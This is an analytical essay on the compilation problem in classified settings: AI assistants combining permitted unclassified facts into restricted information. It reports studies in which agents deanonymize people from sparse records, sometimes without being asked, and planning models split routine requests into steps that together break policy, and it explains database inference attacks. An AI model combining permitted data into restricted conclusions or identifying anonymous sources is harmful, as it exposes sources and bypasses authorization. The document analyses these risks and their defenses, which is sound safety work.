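Section 1.7(e) of Order 13526 permits the government to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not and that meets the order's standards for classification. For example, a ship's schedule, a crane's maintenance record and a guard roster might all be unclassified but together show when a port will load missiles.

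This rule breaks an assumption behind filtered retrieval, separate adapters and label tracking. All of them treat a combination as no more restricted than the join of its parts. The join of two UNCLASSIFIED labels is UNCLASSIFIED, but under the compilation rule the correct label may be higher:

label(x and y together) > label(x) ⊔ label(y)

A check that looks at one document at a time can't find the problem, however accurate it is, because each document is permitted on its own. An agency could label sensitive combinations separately, but 10,000 facts form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Officials can list the combinations they already worry about, but an assistant might assemble others.

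Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led Task Force Lima, the Pentagon group that studied generative AI. When an audience member asked about this risk in February 2024, Lugo said about five people had already raised it that day. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that Lugo could not officially call it a problem yet but could "theorize pretty confidently" that models could combine unclassified data into classified information. People could already do this, but language models could do it faster and reach more material. Lugo mentioned maintenance manuals, and scattered details that together show where a unit will be and when. Lugo also doubted whether anyone could trust a model's output to be real, so a reviewer may have to decide how to mark a troop movement that the model invented.

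The Army has already combined such material. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes models trained on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. Ruiz and Sell downloaded the text from the Internet with simple scripts, and for the latest model they turned it into about 500,000 questions and answers. Since every source was public, only a review of the combined text could have found a compilation problem.

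### The inference problem in databases

Database designers have known about a version of this problem since the 1970s. Suppose a database holds payments to 20 sources, only one of them in Shanghai. To protect individuals, it blocks any total that covers fewer than five sources. A user asks for the total paid to all 20, then for the total paid to the 19 outside Shanghai. Both answers are permitted, and the difference between them is the Shanghai source's payment.

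In 1979, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz called this kind of padding a tracker and showed that rules about group size rarely stop it. Designers have since tried adding random noise to answers, which works for statistics but would ruin a report whose value lies in an exact date and place. They have also tried recording each user's queries and refusing any that would complete an inference.

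These defenses work best when the data is in known columns and the designer can specify how one value determines another. But an assistant reads prose, and it can also draw on what its model learned in training. The model may have learned that a certain crane lifts only missile canisters, even if no document in the agency's library mentions this.

### Facts removed from the training data

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that models might one day reveal secrets, such as a military strategy, by combining data, though it called for further analysis of how likely this was. Later experiments tested a simple form of this, in which the secret was missing from the training data but hints about it remained.

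In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five hidden ones, which had code names such as "City 50337". The model saw 5,045 examples for each hidden city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No example gave a hidden city's real name, but the trained model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the examples again. In other tasks, models inferred a coin's bias from individual flips and a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

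GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the researchers called the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex patterns. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used descriptions of invented chatbots from its training to infer which chatbot had produced a set of replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did not show this ability. These models are much less capable than current ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what a model could infer today.

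*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) examines a limit on how small models similar to GPT-2 combine facts. A model may learn who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born, yet fail to give the birth year of Barack's wife if the two facts appeared only separately in its training data. The limit applies to answers the model gives without intermediate steps. An assistant that retrieves both facts and writes out its reasoning doesn't need to combine them this way.

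Removing a whole subject works better than removing one fact. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers kept models from learning hazardous biology by filtering documents on it out of the training data. One strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. An agency that wanted to hide one port's missile shipments this way might have to remove most of its material on shipping, including what the Iraq analyst needs.

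### Agents that identify people

A report with a source's name removed may still contain enough detail to identify that person. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents could identify people from such details. In one test, the agent received a few of one Netflix user's film ratings, with some scores and dates altered, and had to find that user's record among 1,000 anonymous ones. The table compares the agent's success rate with that of a specialized method from 2008, at that method's better setting.

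| Ratings given to the agent | 2008 method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With only two ratings, GPT-5 was clearly better than the older method, which scored 56.0% at its other setting. With more ratings, the differences were small. The larger change is that the task required less skill, since the agents had only plain-language instructions and no specially designed algorithm.

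Ko and colleagues also gave a web-connected agent 40 anonymous search histories that AOL had released in 2006 and confirmed the identities it proposed for 10 of them. In artificial cases, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 tasks without being asked to identify anyone. An analyst could therefore learn who a source is by asking for an ordinary summary. Instructions to protect privacy made the agents identify people less often but made them worse at their assigned work.

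Other studies used current public data. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific publications, using widely available models and a few prompts. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer. It produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in under 10 minutes, for less than $3 each. An intelligence source may leave fewer public traces than the ordinary people in these studies, but an analyst on a classified network also has travel records and intercepted messages to compare with the report.

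### Plans made of harmless steps

An assistant can assemble a forbidden result even when the user's request looks harmless. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, gave a planning model 14 routine-sounding business requests, which the model, rather than the user, split into steps. For 10 of the 14 (71%), the model's plan broke company policy although every step passed its own check.

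The 71% is weak evidence that agents can combine permitted data into something the user isn't allowed to have, although *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites it as direct evidence. Only three of the 14 requests concerned combinations of personnel facts, and most of the others involved sending data outside the company or changing systems without approval. Ahad and colleagues also report that reviewing the whole plan caught all 10 cases. But a plan counted as a case only if one of their detectors had flagged it, so the perfect score is partly a result of how they defined a case.

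The better argument for checking whole plans is that permission for each step doesn't settle whether the user may see the combined result. Tallam describes one agent that reads data set X, a second that reads data set Y and a third that combines the results. Even if prompt injection were blocked, someone would still have to decide whether the user may see the combination, because no attacker is involved.

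### Histories, limits and reviewers

Software could keep a history of what each user has received. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed using such a history to restrict consultants, so that someone who had read one bank's files could no longer read a competitor's. An agency could apply the same rule to any combination of facts that its guides list. If a ship's name, port and loading date were restricted together, an analyst who had received two of them couldn't get the third.

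For listed combinations, this can work reliably within one system. It can't prevent two analysts from comparing notes or account for what either of them has read in a newspaper. The history also grows over an analyst's career, so the restrictions accumulate. The history itself becomes a valuable secret, since a record of everyone's questions shows what the agency is looking for.

If an assistant withholds a date only when it would complete a real secret, the refusal confirms the secret, as with its other refusals. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a remedy for databases in 2005. The software decides whether to refuse based on the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without using the true answer to the new question. The user could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. However, the software also refuses many questions whose answers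 would have been harmless.

Limits on cumulative access are simpler. A cap of 50 reports a day would stop someone from copying an archive, and a release budget can limit the total information given out in short answers. Neither limit measures how sensitive a combination is, and three reports may be enough to identify a source. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents and name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems.

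Models can also look for dangerous combinations. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested this with several agents that each held part of a sensitive fact. When each agent tried to infer the questioner's goal, the agents leaked less but also gave fewer useful answers. Consulting one another before replying gave them a better trade-off between protection and usefulness. On a classified network, agents that share information this way may themselves assemble the restricted combination, so they would have to run at the combination's higher classification level.

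Human review is the established method. The Department of the Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) sets out six steps for offices that combine data:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Assess how serious they are.
3. Determine how sensitive the combined data is.
4. Check the planned uses against the protections.
5. Put the protections in place.
6. Monitor them and reassess every year.

In the Department of the Army's six-step process, the office combining the information leads the review, and an original classification authority decides whether the result counts as a compilation. Owners of approved systems may instead certify each year that their existing security process covers the same issues. The six-step process suits a planned event, such as joining two databases, but an assistant may create a new combination with every answer, which is far too often for such a review. The process could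 still help decide which libraries to connect to an assistant.

Reviewing only suspicious answers reduces the work, but perhaps not enough. Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 summaries a day, of which 100 reveal a restricted combination, and a checking model performs as well as the algorithms did on the 1970s cables. The checking model would flag 90 of the 100, along with up to 1,089 harmless summaries. Reviewers would have to read almost 1,200 summaries to find those 90, and would never see the other ten.

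### The cost of strict limits

Combining scattered facts is most of what intelligence analysts do, so a system that treated every new combination as suspect would interfere with the work it was meant to support. Over-classification makes this worse, because officials who mark many single facts too high will probably be just as cautious about combinations, and analysts will lose access to harmless conclusions. Wallin thinks the vast majority of information isn't sensitive enough for misclassifying it to be a serious worry.

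The benefit depends on who else has the pieces. If all of them are public, a foreign intelligence service can use a commercial model to combine them, and blocking an agency's own assistant from doing the same mainly keeps its analysts from learning what the adversary already knows. Agencies might then do better to publish fewer of them. Wallin warned that faster declassification could increase this danger, because an adversary can assemble the released fragments.

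Strict limits are easier to justify when some of the pieces exist only on the classified network and when officials can name the combination in advance. The identity of a source is the clearest case. An agency could list the details that would identify the source aboard the missile ship, such as the person's job, shift and recent travel, and let the Iraq analyst's assistant disclose no more than one of them. The analyst would still learn about the shipment. Someone who knows the port would have to write the list and update it whenever the port published a new staff roster.
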